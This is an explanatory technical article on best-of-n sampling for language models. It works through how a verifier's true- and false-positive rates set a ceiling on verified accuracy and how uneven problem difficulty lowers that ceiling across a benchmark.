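# How accurate best-of-n sampling can become when the verifier accepts wrong answers

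## Sampling many answers and submitting one

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model attempts the same problem n times, a separate procedure checks the attempts, and the system submits one of them. The attempts differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. People use the method for mathematics, programming and longer software tasks. Making n attempts takes up to n times as much computation as making one.

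Each attempt is called a sample, and the checking procedure is called the verifier. A verifier can be a suite of unit tests (short programs that check whether code produces the expected outputs for chosen inputs), a proof checker, a second language model prompted to act as a judge, or a reward model, which is trained to score answers numerically. The verifier has to work without the true answer. The system's accuracy is the share of its submissions marked correct by a separate grader that has the true answer.

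A formal proof that passes a proof checker is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls such a checker an oracle verifier and contrasts it with imperfect verifiers, such as unit tests and judge models, which accept some wrong answers. Verifiers outside formal mathematics are usually imperfect, and the wrong answers they accept put a ceiling on accuracy.

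### One problem, 100 samples

Suppose a model generates 100 answers to a problem, and 20 of them are correct. The verifier accepts 18 of the correct answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

All the basic quantities come straight out of this table. (A real batch of 100 would scatter around the underlying probabilities; here the counts match them exactly, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

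- The base rate, $p$, is the probability that one sample on this problem is correct: 20/100 = 0.20.
- The true-positive rate, $t$, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct sample: 18/20 = 0.90.
- The false-positive rate, $f$, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong sample: 8/80 = 0.10.
- The acceptance rate, $s$, is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample drawn at random: 26/100 = 0.26. It follows from the other three, because $s = tp + f(1-p) = 0.18 + 0.08$.
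- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 18/26, or about 69%. The other 8/26, about 31%, is the wrong share.

The false-positive rate and the wrong share are easy to confuse. Both count the same eight samples, but the false-positive rate divides them by the 80 wrong samples, which gives 10%, while the wrong share divides them by the 26 accepted samples, which gives 31%. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones four to one on this problem, so even a verifier that passes only one wrong answer in ten can have a wrong share this high.

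Papers define the "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, divides by the number of incorrect samples, as above. Stroebl and colleagues also refer to a model's "false positive rate", but the corresponding plot shows accuracy among solutions that pass the tests, so their rate is the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking the denominators first.

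### Choosing the answer to submit

The simplest rule, first-accepted selection, is to draw samples one at a time and submit the first one that the verifier accepts. Some systems instead draw all n samples and submit one of the accepted samples at random. The two procedures have the same accuracy because samples arrive in no particular order, so the first accepted sample is already a random accepted sample. Stopping at the first acceptance avoids drawing the remaining samples, which, as Iyengar points out, cannot raise the chance that the submission on that problem is correct.

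Top-score selection needs a verifier that gives scores. The system draws all n samples and submits the one with the highest score, so any extra sample can change the result by outscoring the current leader. Accuracy therefore depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct, which can be higher or lower than the precision across all accepted answers.

"Best-of-n" can refer to either rule. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) and Bay and Yearick's *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) use the term for submitting the highest-scoring solution. Iyengar uses it for both rules and gives a separate formula for each. Stroebl and colleagues call one rule ranking and the other verification, but that usage has not become standard, partly because many people also call a reward model a verifier. Readers therefore can't tell from a phrase like "best-of-64 accuracy"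 how the system chose its answer.

A verifier can also reject every sample. Under first-accepted selection, the system then submits nothing. This abstention usually counts as a failure, so at n = 1 adding a verifier can lower accuracy. The model in the table is correct on 20% of single attempts without a verifier (its single-shot accuracy), but submits a correct answer only 18% of the time with one. Accuracy falls because the verifier rejects two of the twenty correct samples and there is no second attempt.

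Iyengar found a larger effect of the same kind in data from a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. With one attempt per issue, filtering through a language-model judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Taking more samples soon makes up for this kind of loss. In the table's example, the chance that the verifier rejects ten samples in a row is $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%.

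Whether an abstention should count as a failure depends on the application. In one experiment, Stroebl and colleagues give abstentions a reward of zero and penalize wrong submissions, so abstaining scores better than submitting buggy code. Top-score selection never abstains unless the operator sets a minimum score.

### Coverage and verified accuracy

Coverage, which many papers write as pass@n, is the probability that at least one of the n samples is correct. If the samples on a problem are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.20, coverage is 67% at five samples, 89% at ten and 99% at twenty. For any problem where $p$ is above zero, coverage approaches 100% as n grows.

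Verified accuracy is the probability that the one submitted answer is correct. It cannot exceed coverage, and it equals coverage only if the verifier selects a correct sample whenever there is one. In the table, the batch of 100 contains 20 correct samples, so its coverage is 100%, but an answer picked at random from those the verifier accepts is correct only 69% of the time. Another 100 samples would add an average of 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones to those accepted, so the accuracy would stay at 69%.

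Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a small controlled version of this comparison. A model with one billion parameters answered 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, 32 times each, and 20.9% of the samples were correct. Hou then used verifiers of different quality to select from these same samples, so coverage stayed constant. A perfect verifier reached 77.2% accuracy, which equals the coverage. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, to 28.7% with 30% flipped, and to 21.1% with half flipped, which is no better than a random pick. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%.

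Hou's study is a single-author preprint with artificial errors, and real verifiers don't fail at random. Its 10% case has almost the same rates as the table: a base rate near 0.20, a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Accuracy should be about 69% according to the table, but Hou measured 53.1%. The table describes one problem, whereas Hou's figure is an average over hundreds of questions that vary widely in difficulty. If every question had a base rate of 20.9%, 32 samples would include a correct answer for practically all of them, but they did so for only 77.2%. Using an average base rate in a calculation meant for a single problem can therefore be badly misleading.

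### The gap at thousands of samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made coverage a standard measure for repeated sampling. The study drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Coverage kept rising over almost the whole range of sample counts. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

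For software, Brown and colleagues treated coverage as the success rate, reasoning that unit tests can identify a working solution automatically. But the tests that would choose the submission also graded it, so verified accuracy necessarily equals coverage, and a wrong program that passes the tests counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues note that, in general, such errors go undetected when one test suite serves as both verifier and benchmark.

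Brown and colleagues did report other faults in the tests. For 34 SWE-bench Lite issues (11.3%), the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On 35 of 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least some solutions that the dataset lists as correct, so the true-positive rate on those problems was below one.

On mathematics problems, coverage kept rising with more samples, but selection accuracy barely improved. Word problems have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: take the most common final answer (majority voting), take the sample that a reward model scores highest, or take a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On 128 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at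 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for where selection levels off: around 100 samples in the main text, before 100 in a figure caption, and several hundred in the abstract. By any of these figures, more than nine thousand of the samples per problem added almost no accuracy.

One might suspect that the rare correct samples were lucky guesses, in which case no verifier could have been expected to find them. Brown and colleagues checked this by hand on GSM8K, where they read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and judged more than 90% of it valid. So there was something for a better verifier to recognise. (They also found that one question had a wrong answer in the key. It was the only question that the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never got "right" in 10,000 attempts.)

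In October 2026 Iyengar reanalyzed the samples that Brown's group had released and also found that majority voting on MATH stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The original paper's figure of 41.41% is slightly lower, but it is for the method that gained most, which may not be the most accurate one. Because the reanalysis uses the same samples, it confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence. The models are also small and now old, so 43% is not a measure of what voting achieves today.

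Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, as the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If 30 of the 80 wrong answers in the earlier example of 100 samples are the same number, they outvote the 20 correct ones, and that number would win even more reliably with 10,000 samples. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call the difference between that share and coverage the identifiability gap, which is the share of problems on which the model produces a correct answer that the system cannot pick out.

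The flat voting curve is therefore weak evidence about verifiers that accept or reject answers, since a vote only counts how often each answer occurs. Bay and Yearick set aside the errors of an imperfect verifier as a second, independent ceiling. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coverage, which more sampling supplies, from reliable selection, which needs information about the candidates beyond how often they occur, such as the results of running tests or checking a proof.

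Unit tests and judge models do supply such information, but with some errors. Stroebl and colleagues argue that these errors limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn, and that the limit can keep a weak model below the accuracy a strong model reaches in a single attempt. In the 100-sample example, accuracy seemed to stay at about 69% however many more samples the model drew. In general, the level at which verified accuracy stops rising depends on the base rate and the verifier's two error rates.

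## Calculating the accuracy ceiling for a single problem

Under first-accepted selection, each draw yields an accepted correct sample with probability $tp$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $f(1-p)$. Otherwise, with probability $1-s$, the verifier rejects the sample and the system draws again. For the problem in the previous section, where $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.74.

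To submit a correct answer on the third draw, the system needs two rejections and then the acceptance of a correct sample. The probability of that is $0.74 \times 0.74 \times 0.18$, or about 0.10. For the $k$-th draw it is $(1-s)^{k-1}tp$. Since the system submits only once, its chance of submitting a correct answer within n draws is the sum of these terms, which form a geometric series. Writing $V_n$ for verified accuracy with n samples:

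$$V_n = tp + (1-s)\,tp + \dots + (1-s)^{n-1}\,tp = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The fraction $tp/s$ is the precision of the verifier's acceptances, and the bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one answer in n draws. (If $s = 0$, the verifier accepts nothing and accuracy is zero.) Only the bracket depends on n, and it tends to 1 as n grows, so verified accuracy tends to $tp/s$, the accuracy ceiling. Accuracy never falls as n grows, because each extra draw adds a nonnegative term to the sum.

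In the example, the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69.2%:

| Samples (n) | Coverage | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 31.3% | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 65.8% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 68.7% | 30.5% | 0.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0% |

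Extra samples turn abstentions into correct and wrong submissions, always in the ratio 18 to 8. Once no abstentions remain, more samples cannot raise accuracy.

After $n$ samples, accuracy falls short of the ceiling by $(1-s)^n$ times the ceiling. In the example, each extra sample removes 26% of the remaining gap, and 16 samples are enough to reach 99% of the ceiling. In general, reaching a fraction $q$ of the ceiling takes $\ln(1-q)/\ln(1-s)$ samples, rounded up. A system that stops at the first accepted answer rarely draws all the samples it is allowed. With no limit, it draws $1/s$ samples on average, which is 3.8 in the example.

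Iyengar gives a bound on the gap that holds when the base rate is unknown. The acceptance rate is a weighted average of $t$ and $f$, so it is at least the smaller of the two. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the gap after n samples is at most $0.9^n$ times the ceiling, so 44 samples are enough to reach 99% of the ceiling on any problem where the verifier has those rates. With $f = 0.001$, the same guarantee takes about 4,600 samples. A verifier that accepts more wrong answers reaches its ceiling in fewer samples, partly because those wrong answers end the search early.

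### Batches, and batches from several models

Iyengar proves the formula for a system that draws all n samples at once and submits a random accepted one. The proof assigns each sample an imaginary arrival time, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, so that submitting a random accepted sample is the same as submitting the accepted sample that arrives first. A sample arriving at time $u$ has probability $tp\,(1-su)^{n-1}$ of being correct and submitted, because the verifier must accept it and none of the other $n-1$ samples can be both accepted and earlier. Integrating over $u$ and multiplying by n gives the formula above.

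This longer route has the advantage that it still works when the samples come from different models, each with its own rates. Suppose a second model has a base rate of only 0.05 on the example problem and faces the same verifier. Its own ceiling is 0.045/0.14, or 32%. If half the samples come from each model, the ceiling is (0.18 + 0.045)/(0.26 + 0.14), or 56%. The ceiling of a mixture is an average of the separate ceilings, weighted by how many accepted samples each model supplies, so on a single problem it can never beat the better model's ceiling. (Over a set of problems mixing can still pay, if the models fail on different ones.)

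### The ceiling as odds

It is easier to see what determines the ceiling if one works with odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Among accepted samples, the correct ones occur at rate $tp$ and the wrong ones at rate $f(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{odds of being right after acceptance} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is the odds that a sample is right before the verifier checks it, and the verifier's acceptance multiplies those odds by $t/f$. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or 69.2%.

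The same verifier produces very different ceilings on different problems. When half the samples are correct, it turns even odds of a correct answer into 9 to 1, a ceiling of 90%. When one sample in a hundred is correct, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11, a ceiling of 8.3%. So "this verifier gives 90% accuracy" is incomplete without the base rate of correct samples.

The ceiling depends on $t$ and $f$ only through their ratio $t/f$. A stricter verifier with $t = 0.45$ and $f = 0.05$ has the same ratio as the one in the example, so it has the same ceiling of 69.2%, but it needs 34 samples to come within 1% of that ceiling, while the original needs 16. Making a verifier stricter raises the ceiling only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

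### The false-positive rate that a target allows

Someone who needs a certain accuracy can turn the odds formula round. For the ceiling to equal a target $A$, the false-positive rate must be

$$f = t \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-A}{A}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$, reaching a 90% ceiling requires a false-positive rate $f$ of at most $0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.111 \approx 0.025$. The example verifier's rate is four times that. With $t$ kept at 0.9, the largest false-positive rates that allow a given ceiling are as follows.

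| Base rate (p) | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.91% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 0.05 | 4.7% | 0.53% | 0.048% |
| 0.01 | 0.91% | 0.10% | 0.009% |

The entry for $p = 0.01$ and a 90% ceiling is about 0.001, so the verifier can accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. For those 90 to make up 90% of everything accepted, the verifier can accept only 10 of the 9,900 wrong answers. A verifier that accepted one wrong answer in ten would accept 990 of them.

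For small $p$, the permitted false-positive rate is nearly proportional to the base rate. The extra coverage from very large numbers of samples comes from problems with small $p$. Brown and colleagues point out that correct samples can make up 1% or less of the total, and that a verifier then has to find "the needle in the haystack". After a few hundred samples, coverage on a problem with $p = 0.01$ is close to 100%, but verified accuracy on that problem may still be below 10%.

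Improving the true-positive rate doesn't help much here. Suppose $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, which gives a ceiling of 47.6%. Raising $t$ to 1 lifts the ceiling only to 50.3%, whereas halving $f$ lifts it to 64.5%. Once a verifier accepts most correct answers, $t$ can't rise much further, but $f$ can keep falling by factors of two or ten.

The inverted formula gives the value of $f$ at which the *ceiling* equals the target. A real system draws a finite number of samples and always stays slightly below its ceiling, so it needs a lower $f$ to reach the target. At $p = 0.01$ and $t = 0.9$, halving $f$ again from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the ceiling to about 95%, and verified accuracy then passes 90% at around 310 samples.

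### Perfect, useless and overcautious verifiers

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, $f = 0$ and the ceiling is 100% on any problem where $tp$ is above zero. The formula reduces to $1-(1-tp)^n$, which is coverage with a slightly lower success rate per sample. In the example, ten samples would give 86.3% accuracy, against 89.3% coverage. The verifier still rejects some correct samples, but drawing more samples makes up for them.

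Stroebl and colleagues are referring to this case when they call false negatives "less of a problem" for oracle verifiers such as proof checkers, since the system can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. The exception they note is a verifier that rejects every correct solution to a problem, though they say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. In that case $t = 0$, and the accuracy would be zero at every n.

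The argument doesn't carry over to verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers, because a wrong answer may be accepted before a correct one is. Suppose the example verifier accepts only 45% of correct answers and still accepts 10% of wrong ones. The ceiling drops from 69.2% to 52.9%, and accuracy at ten samples drops from 65.8% to 44.7%. Convergence also slows, taking 25 samples to come within 1% of the ceiling. False rejections are harmless in the long run only if $f$ is zero or falls in proportion to $t$.

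When $t = f$, the verifier's acceptance doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct, so the ceiling is $p$. With $p = 20\%$, a verifier that accepts everything gives 20% accuracy at every n. If it instead accepts half of all answers at random, accuracy starts at 10% and climbs towards 20%, but only because extra samples make abstentions rarer. When $t < f$, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and even unlimited sampling is less accurate than a single unchecked attempt.

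If the base rate is zero and $f$ is above zero, the ceiling is 0%. The model never solves the problem, but the system will eventually submit an answer, and more samples only make a wrong submission more likely.

Lowering $f$ while holding $t$ fixed improves best-of-n accuracy for every n of at least 2. In the sum $tp + (1-s)\,tp + \dots$, a lower $f$ reduces $s$ and so increases every term after the first. It makes no difference at n = 1, where there is no other sample to choose. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that use tools to check answers, proves the special case in which the model is right half the time and the verifier scores each answer 0 or 1.

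### Submitting something when the verifier rejects everything

So far, the system has submitted nothing when the verifier rejects all n samples. It could instead submit one of them at random. This raises accuracy by the chance that the verifier rejects all n samples times the chance that a rejected sample is correct, which is $(1-s)^{n-1}\,p(1-t)$.

In the example, this raises accuracy by 2 percentage points at n = 1 (from 18% to 20%), 0.6 points at n = 5, and about 0.1 points at n = 10. The ceiling stays the same because, with enough samples, the verifier almost always accepts at least one answer.

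With this fallback, using an informative verifier can no longer be less accurate than using none. At n = 1 the system submits its only sample whatever the verdict, so accuracy equals the base rate. The loss Iyengar found when filtering single attempts on SWE-bench Verified would disappear.

Submitting a random reject when the verifier rejects every sample produces many wrong submissions, because only 2.7% of rejected samples in the example are correct (0.02 out of 0.74). At n = 5, the verifier rejects every sample in 22.2% of runs, so this fallback submits a correct answer in 0.6% of all runs and a wrong one in 21.6%. It makes sense on a benchmark that scores blanks and errors the same, but much less sense for code that goes straight into use.

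After $n-1$ rejections, a system with this fallback can also submit the final sample without checking it. If the verifier would have accepted that sample, the system would have submitted it anyway, and if not, the sample is as likely to be correct as any other rejected sample. Skipping the check therefore saves one call to the verifier without changing the accuracy.

### Small numbers of samples

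With few samples, an imperfect verifier behaves almost like one that never accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar proves a bound on the difference:

$$0 \;\le\; \left[1-(1-tp)^n\right] - V_n \;\le\; n f (1-p)$$

The term in square brackets is the accuracy with an imaginary verifier that has the same true-positive rate but never accepts a wrong answer ($f = 0$). To prove the bound, Iyengar runs both verifiers on the same samples in the same order. They accept the same correct answers, so their submissions can differ only if the real verifier accepts at least one wrong answer. The probability of that in $n$ samples is at most $nf(1-p)$.

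In the running example, the bound is too loose to be very useful. At five samples it allows a difference of up to 40 percentage points, while the true difference is 9 (62.9% against 53.9%). The bound is loose because accepting a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the batch also contains an accepted correct answer that the system could have submitted. The bound is informative when $nf$ is well below 1.

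Take a problem with $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, whose ceiling is 47.6%. Accuracy with this verifier, and with one that has $f = 0$, would be:

| Samples (n) | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 99.99% |

At ten samples, the two verifiers' accuracies are too close for a trial of that size to realistically tell them apart. At a thousand samples, one is nearly perfect and the other is wrong more than half the time. Extrapolating an accuracy curve from a short run is therefore risky, because the early part mostly reflects how often the model is right, and the false-positive rate becomes the main influence only later.

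### The same limit from optimal transport

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, arrive at the same ceiling by a different route. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the starting distribution is the model's usual mix of answers and the target contains only correct ones. A share $1-p$ of the starting mix is wrong and has to be replaced, so $1-p$ is the transport cost. An imperfect verifier achieves only part of the replacement, and the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

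$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}(t-f)\right)$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives an accuracy of $p + p(1-p)(t-f)/s$. The first term is the accuracy of a single unchecked sample, so the second is the gain from using the verifier with unlimited sampling. In the example, the gain is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.26$, or 49.2 percentage points, and adding the original 20% gives 69.2% again. The two formulas always agree because $t - s = (1-p)(t-f)$, so $tp/s - p$ equals the gain.

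*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the same difference, precision minus the model's own accuracy, "verifier gain" and describes it as a bound on what resampling can add. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the gain is largest at a base rate of $p = 0.25$, where the verifier raises accuracy from 25% to 75%. The gain is only 7 points at $p = 0.01$, because nearly all accepted answers are still wrong, and only 9 points at $p = 0.9$, because the model is already right 90% of the time.

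Mukherjee and colleagues describe the final level of accuracy as dictated by Youden's index, their name for $t-f$ (a standard measure from diagnostic testing). That is a little misleading, because $s$ also appears in the formula and depends on the two rates separately. Three verifiers can share an index of 0.8 and have quite different ceilings at $p = 0.2$:

| True-positive rate (t) | False-positive rate (f) | Ceiling |
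| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 55.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 100% |

Much of the paper concerns methods that must keep the submitted answers statistically close to the model's usual output. The paper calls this constraint "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@n. First-accepted selection doesn't apply this constraint, so the constraint doesn't affect its accuracy ceiling.

The experiments used one GSM8K question, the first in the test set that a small Llama model got wrong twice. Mukherjee and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to it with each of several models, built artificial verifiers with chosen error rates, and simulated 5,000 runs of each selection method. The results closely followed the theory. With Qwen3-1.7B, runs averaged about eight draws with the imperfect verifier and about six with the true answer key. But each run drew its samples at random from the stored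 answers, so the samples were independent by construction. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra but is not evidence that samples in a working system are independent.

### When samples are not independent

The formula assumes that $p$, $t$ and $f$ are the same for every draw on a given problem and that no draw affects another. In Iyengar's statement of this condition, whether a sample is correct and whether the verifier accepts it may be related, as they must be for the verifier to be useful, but this pair of outcomes must not depend on any other sample's pair. Running the same prompt repeatedly with fresh randomness satisfies the condition. Showing the model its failed tests before the next attempt violates it because $p$, $t$ and $f$ can then change between attempts.

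Iyengar warns that the formula's omissions include duplicate and near-duplicate answers, which may bias its predictions, especially at large n.

Some samples may be copies of each other, for instance because several attempts continue from the same draft. If ten samples are really five answers that each appear twice, and the verifier treats both copies alike, the system has had only five chances. Accuracy in the example is then 53.9%, not the 65.8% that the formula gives for n = 10. If all ten are copies of one answer, accuracy stays at 18%. As long as new answers keep arriving at the same rates, copies don't lower the ceiling, but the system needs more samples to approach it. Near-duplicates have an effect somewhere between that of exact copies and that of separate attempts, so the number of samples still overstates the number of real attempts.

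The other difficulty arises even when every draw is independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake. Suppose all the wrong samples in the example give the same wrong answer, and the verifier either always accepts it or always rejects it. If it always rejects the answer, the false-positive rate on this problem is 0 and the ceiling is 100%. If it always accepts the answer, the rate is 1 and the ceiling is 0.18/0.98, or 18%. The formula is still exact with the right value of $f$, but it gives the wrong ceiling if $f = 0.1$ is an average over many mistakes on other problems, of which the verifier accepts one in ten.

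## Averaging the ceiling over easy and hard problems

A benchmark counts each problem once, and the system submits at most one answer to each. With unlimited samples, its expected score is therefore the average of the ceilings of the separate problems:

$$\text{benchmark ceiling} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{t_i\,p_i}{s_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of problems, and problem $i$ has its own base rate, true-positive rate and acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts no answers to a problem, that problem contributes zero.

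Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a base rate of 0.38 and the other half 0.02. The average is 0.2, as in the running example, and the verifier still has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. The ceiling is 0.342/0.404, or 84.7%, on an easy problem and 0.018/0.116, or 15.5%, on a hard one. The benchmark ceiling is the average of the two, 50.1%. If every problem had a base rate of 0.2, the benchmark ceiling would be 69.2%.

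### Two shortcuts that give other numbers

In this example, averaging the rates over all problems and putting them into the formula once gives a ceiling of 69.2%, which is 19 points too high. Pooling the accepted samples from the whole benchmark and calculating the share that is correct gives the same figure.

Pooling is inaccurate because it counts each problem once for every accepted sample. With 100 samples per problem, an easy problem has about 40 accepted samples and a hard one about 12. Easy problems then get 78% of the weight, although they account for only half the submissions.

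Pooled precision is still the right figure when someone keeps every accepted sample, for instance to build a training set. It also equals the share of submissions that are correct when each problem gets a single attempt. That share falls with more attempts because more of the submissions then come from hard problems.

The two shortcuts give different results once the false-positive rate varies between problems. In every row below, $t$ is 0.9 and the false-positive rate averages 0.10 over the two kinds of problem.

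| f on easy problems | f on hard problems | Average of the ceilings | Formula with average rates | Pooled accepted samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50.1% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 52.9% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 73.3% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 86.7% | 69.2% | 74.4% |

The formula with average rates gives 69.2% in every row, while the real ceiling ranges from 50% to 87%. Both shortcuts are too low in the last row, so neither is a reliable upper bound.

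### Why spread in difficulty lowers the ceiling

If $t$ and $f$ are the same on every problem, the ceiling depends only on $p$. Writing it as $A(p)$ and using $s = f + (t-f)p$, the first two derivatives are

$$A'(p) = \frac{tf}{s^2}, \qquad A''(p) = -\frac{2tf(t-f)}{s^3}$$

When $t > f > 0$, the second derivative is negative, so $A$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The benchmark ceiling is therefore at most $A(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average base rate, and equals $A(\bar p)$ only if all problems have the same base rate.

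With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, raising the base rate by one percentage point raises the ceiling by about nine points near $p = 0$, but by only a ninth of a point near $p = 1$. If the base rate falls on hard problems and rises by the same amount on easy ones, the ceiling therefore drops far more on the hard problems than it rises on the easy ones.

There is also a lower limit. When $t$ is at least $f$, the ceiling on each problem is at least $p$, so the benchmark ceiling cannot be below $\bar p$. It reaches that limit when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. An average base rate of 0.2 is thus compatible with any benchmark ceiling from 20% to 69.2%, depending on the spread in difficulty. (If $t = f$, spread makes no difference, because the ceiling is then simply $p$.)

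Variation in the verifier's false-positive rate $f$ can have the opposite effect. At a fixed base rate, the ceiling is a convex function of $f$, so spread in $f$ raises the average. If every problem has $p = 0.2$, and the verifier has $f = 0$ on half of them and $f = 0.2$ on the other half, the ceilings are 100% and 52.9%. Their average is 76.5%, compared with 69.2% for a constant $f$ of 0.1. Spread in $t$ lowers the average, but usually only slightly. When all three rates vary, the average depends most on which problems have the false acceptances. False acceptances lower the ceiling least on problems that the model usually solves, which is why the last row of the table has the highest ceiling.

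### How uneven difficulty is in practice

On the 128 MATH problems that Brown's group sampled, Iyengar found that a single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct is correct 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

A crude version of this benchmark comes close to the measurement. Suppose the model never solves those 44 problems and solves the other 84 equally often. For the average base rate to be 27%, the base rate on those 84 must be 41%, which gives 65% coverage at ten samples. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the benchmark ceiling would be about 57%, whereas using the average base rate of 27% would give 77%. Any variation in base rate among the 84 problems would lower the ceiling further.

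The model can solve nearly all of the 44 problems, since it solved all but two of the 128 at least once in the 10,000 samples drawn by Brown and colleagues. But rare correct answers raise accuracy little with an ordinary verifier. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the ceiling on a problem with $p = 0.001$ is 0.9%.

Differences in difficulty between problems also explain most of the gap between Hou's 53.1% on GSM8K and the roughly 69% implied by the average base rate. The beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, is a common way to describe how base rates vary. With parameters of about 0.49 and 1.84, it matches both Hou's average base rate of 20.9% and the coverage of 77.2% at 32 samples. Averaging the ceiling over this distribution gives about 52%.

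Other benchmarks are similarly uneven. Stroebl and colleagues describe the difficulty of programming tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as strongly bimodal, with tasks bunched at the easy and hard ends. Iyengar examined 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified and found that 26 of the 500 issues were resolved by none of the systems, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of them.

Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and both models have solve rates below 5% on 38 of the 128 problems. Iyengar calculates that mixing the two would gain 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

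Verifier error rates also vary between problems. Stroebl and colleagues trace most of their false acceptances to a subset of tasks with poor unit tests. There is also evidence from reinforcement learning, where a model generates a group of answers to each prompt and a verifier decides which to reward. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within such groups and links it to the form of answer the question requires. Differences in error rate between problems would produce such a correlation.

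On hard problems, the ceiling is high only if $f$ is well below $p$. Bae (2026) encountered this limit in *Give Up to Get More* while testing ways to direct attempts towards solvable problems. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%, but this gain almost disappeared with a verifier that accepted 5% of wrong answers.

### Why coverage follows a power law

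On a single problem, the chance that all n samples are wrong is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks exponentially. Average coverage over a benchmark usually rises much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it often fits $\exp(-an^{-b})$, with positive constants $a$ and $b$, so its negative logarithm is a power law in n. This formula fits some curves poorly, such as the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

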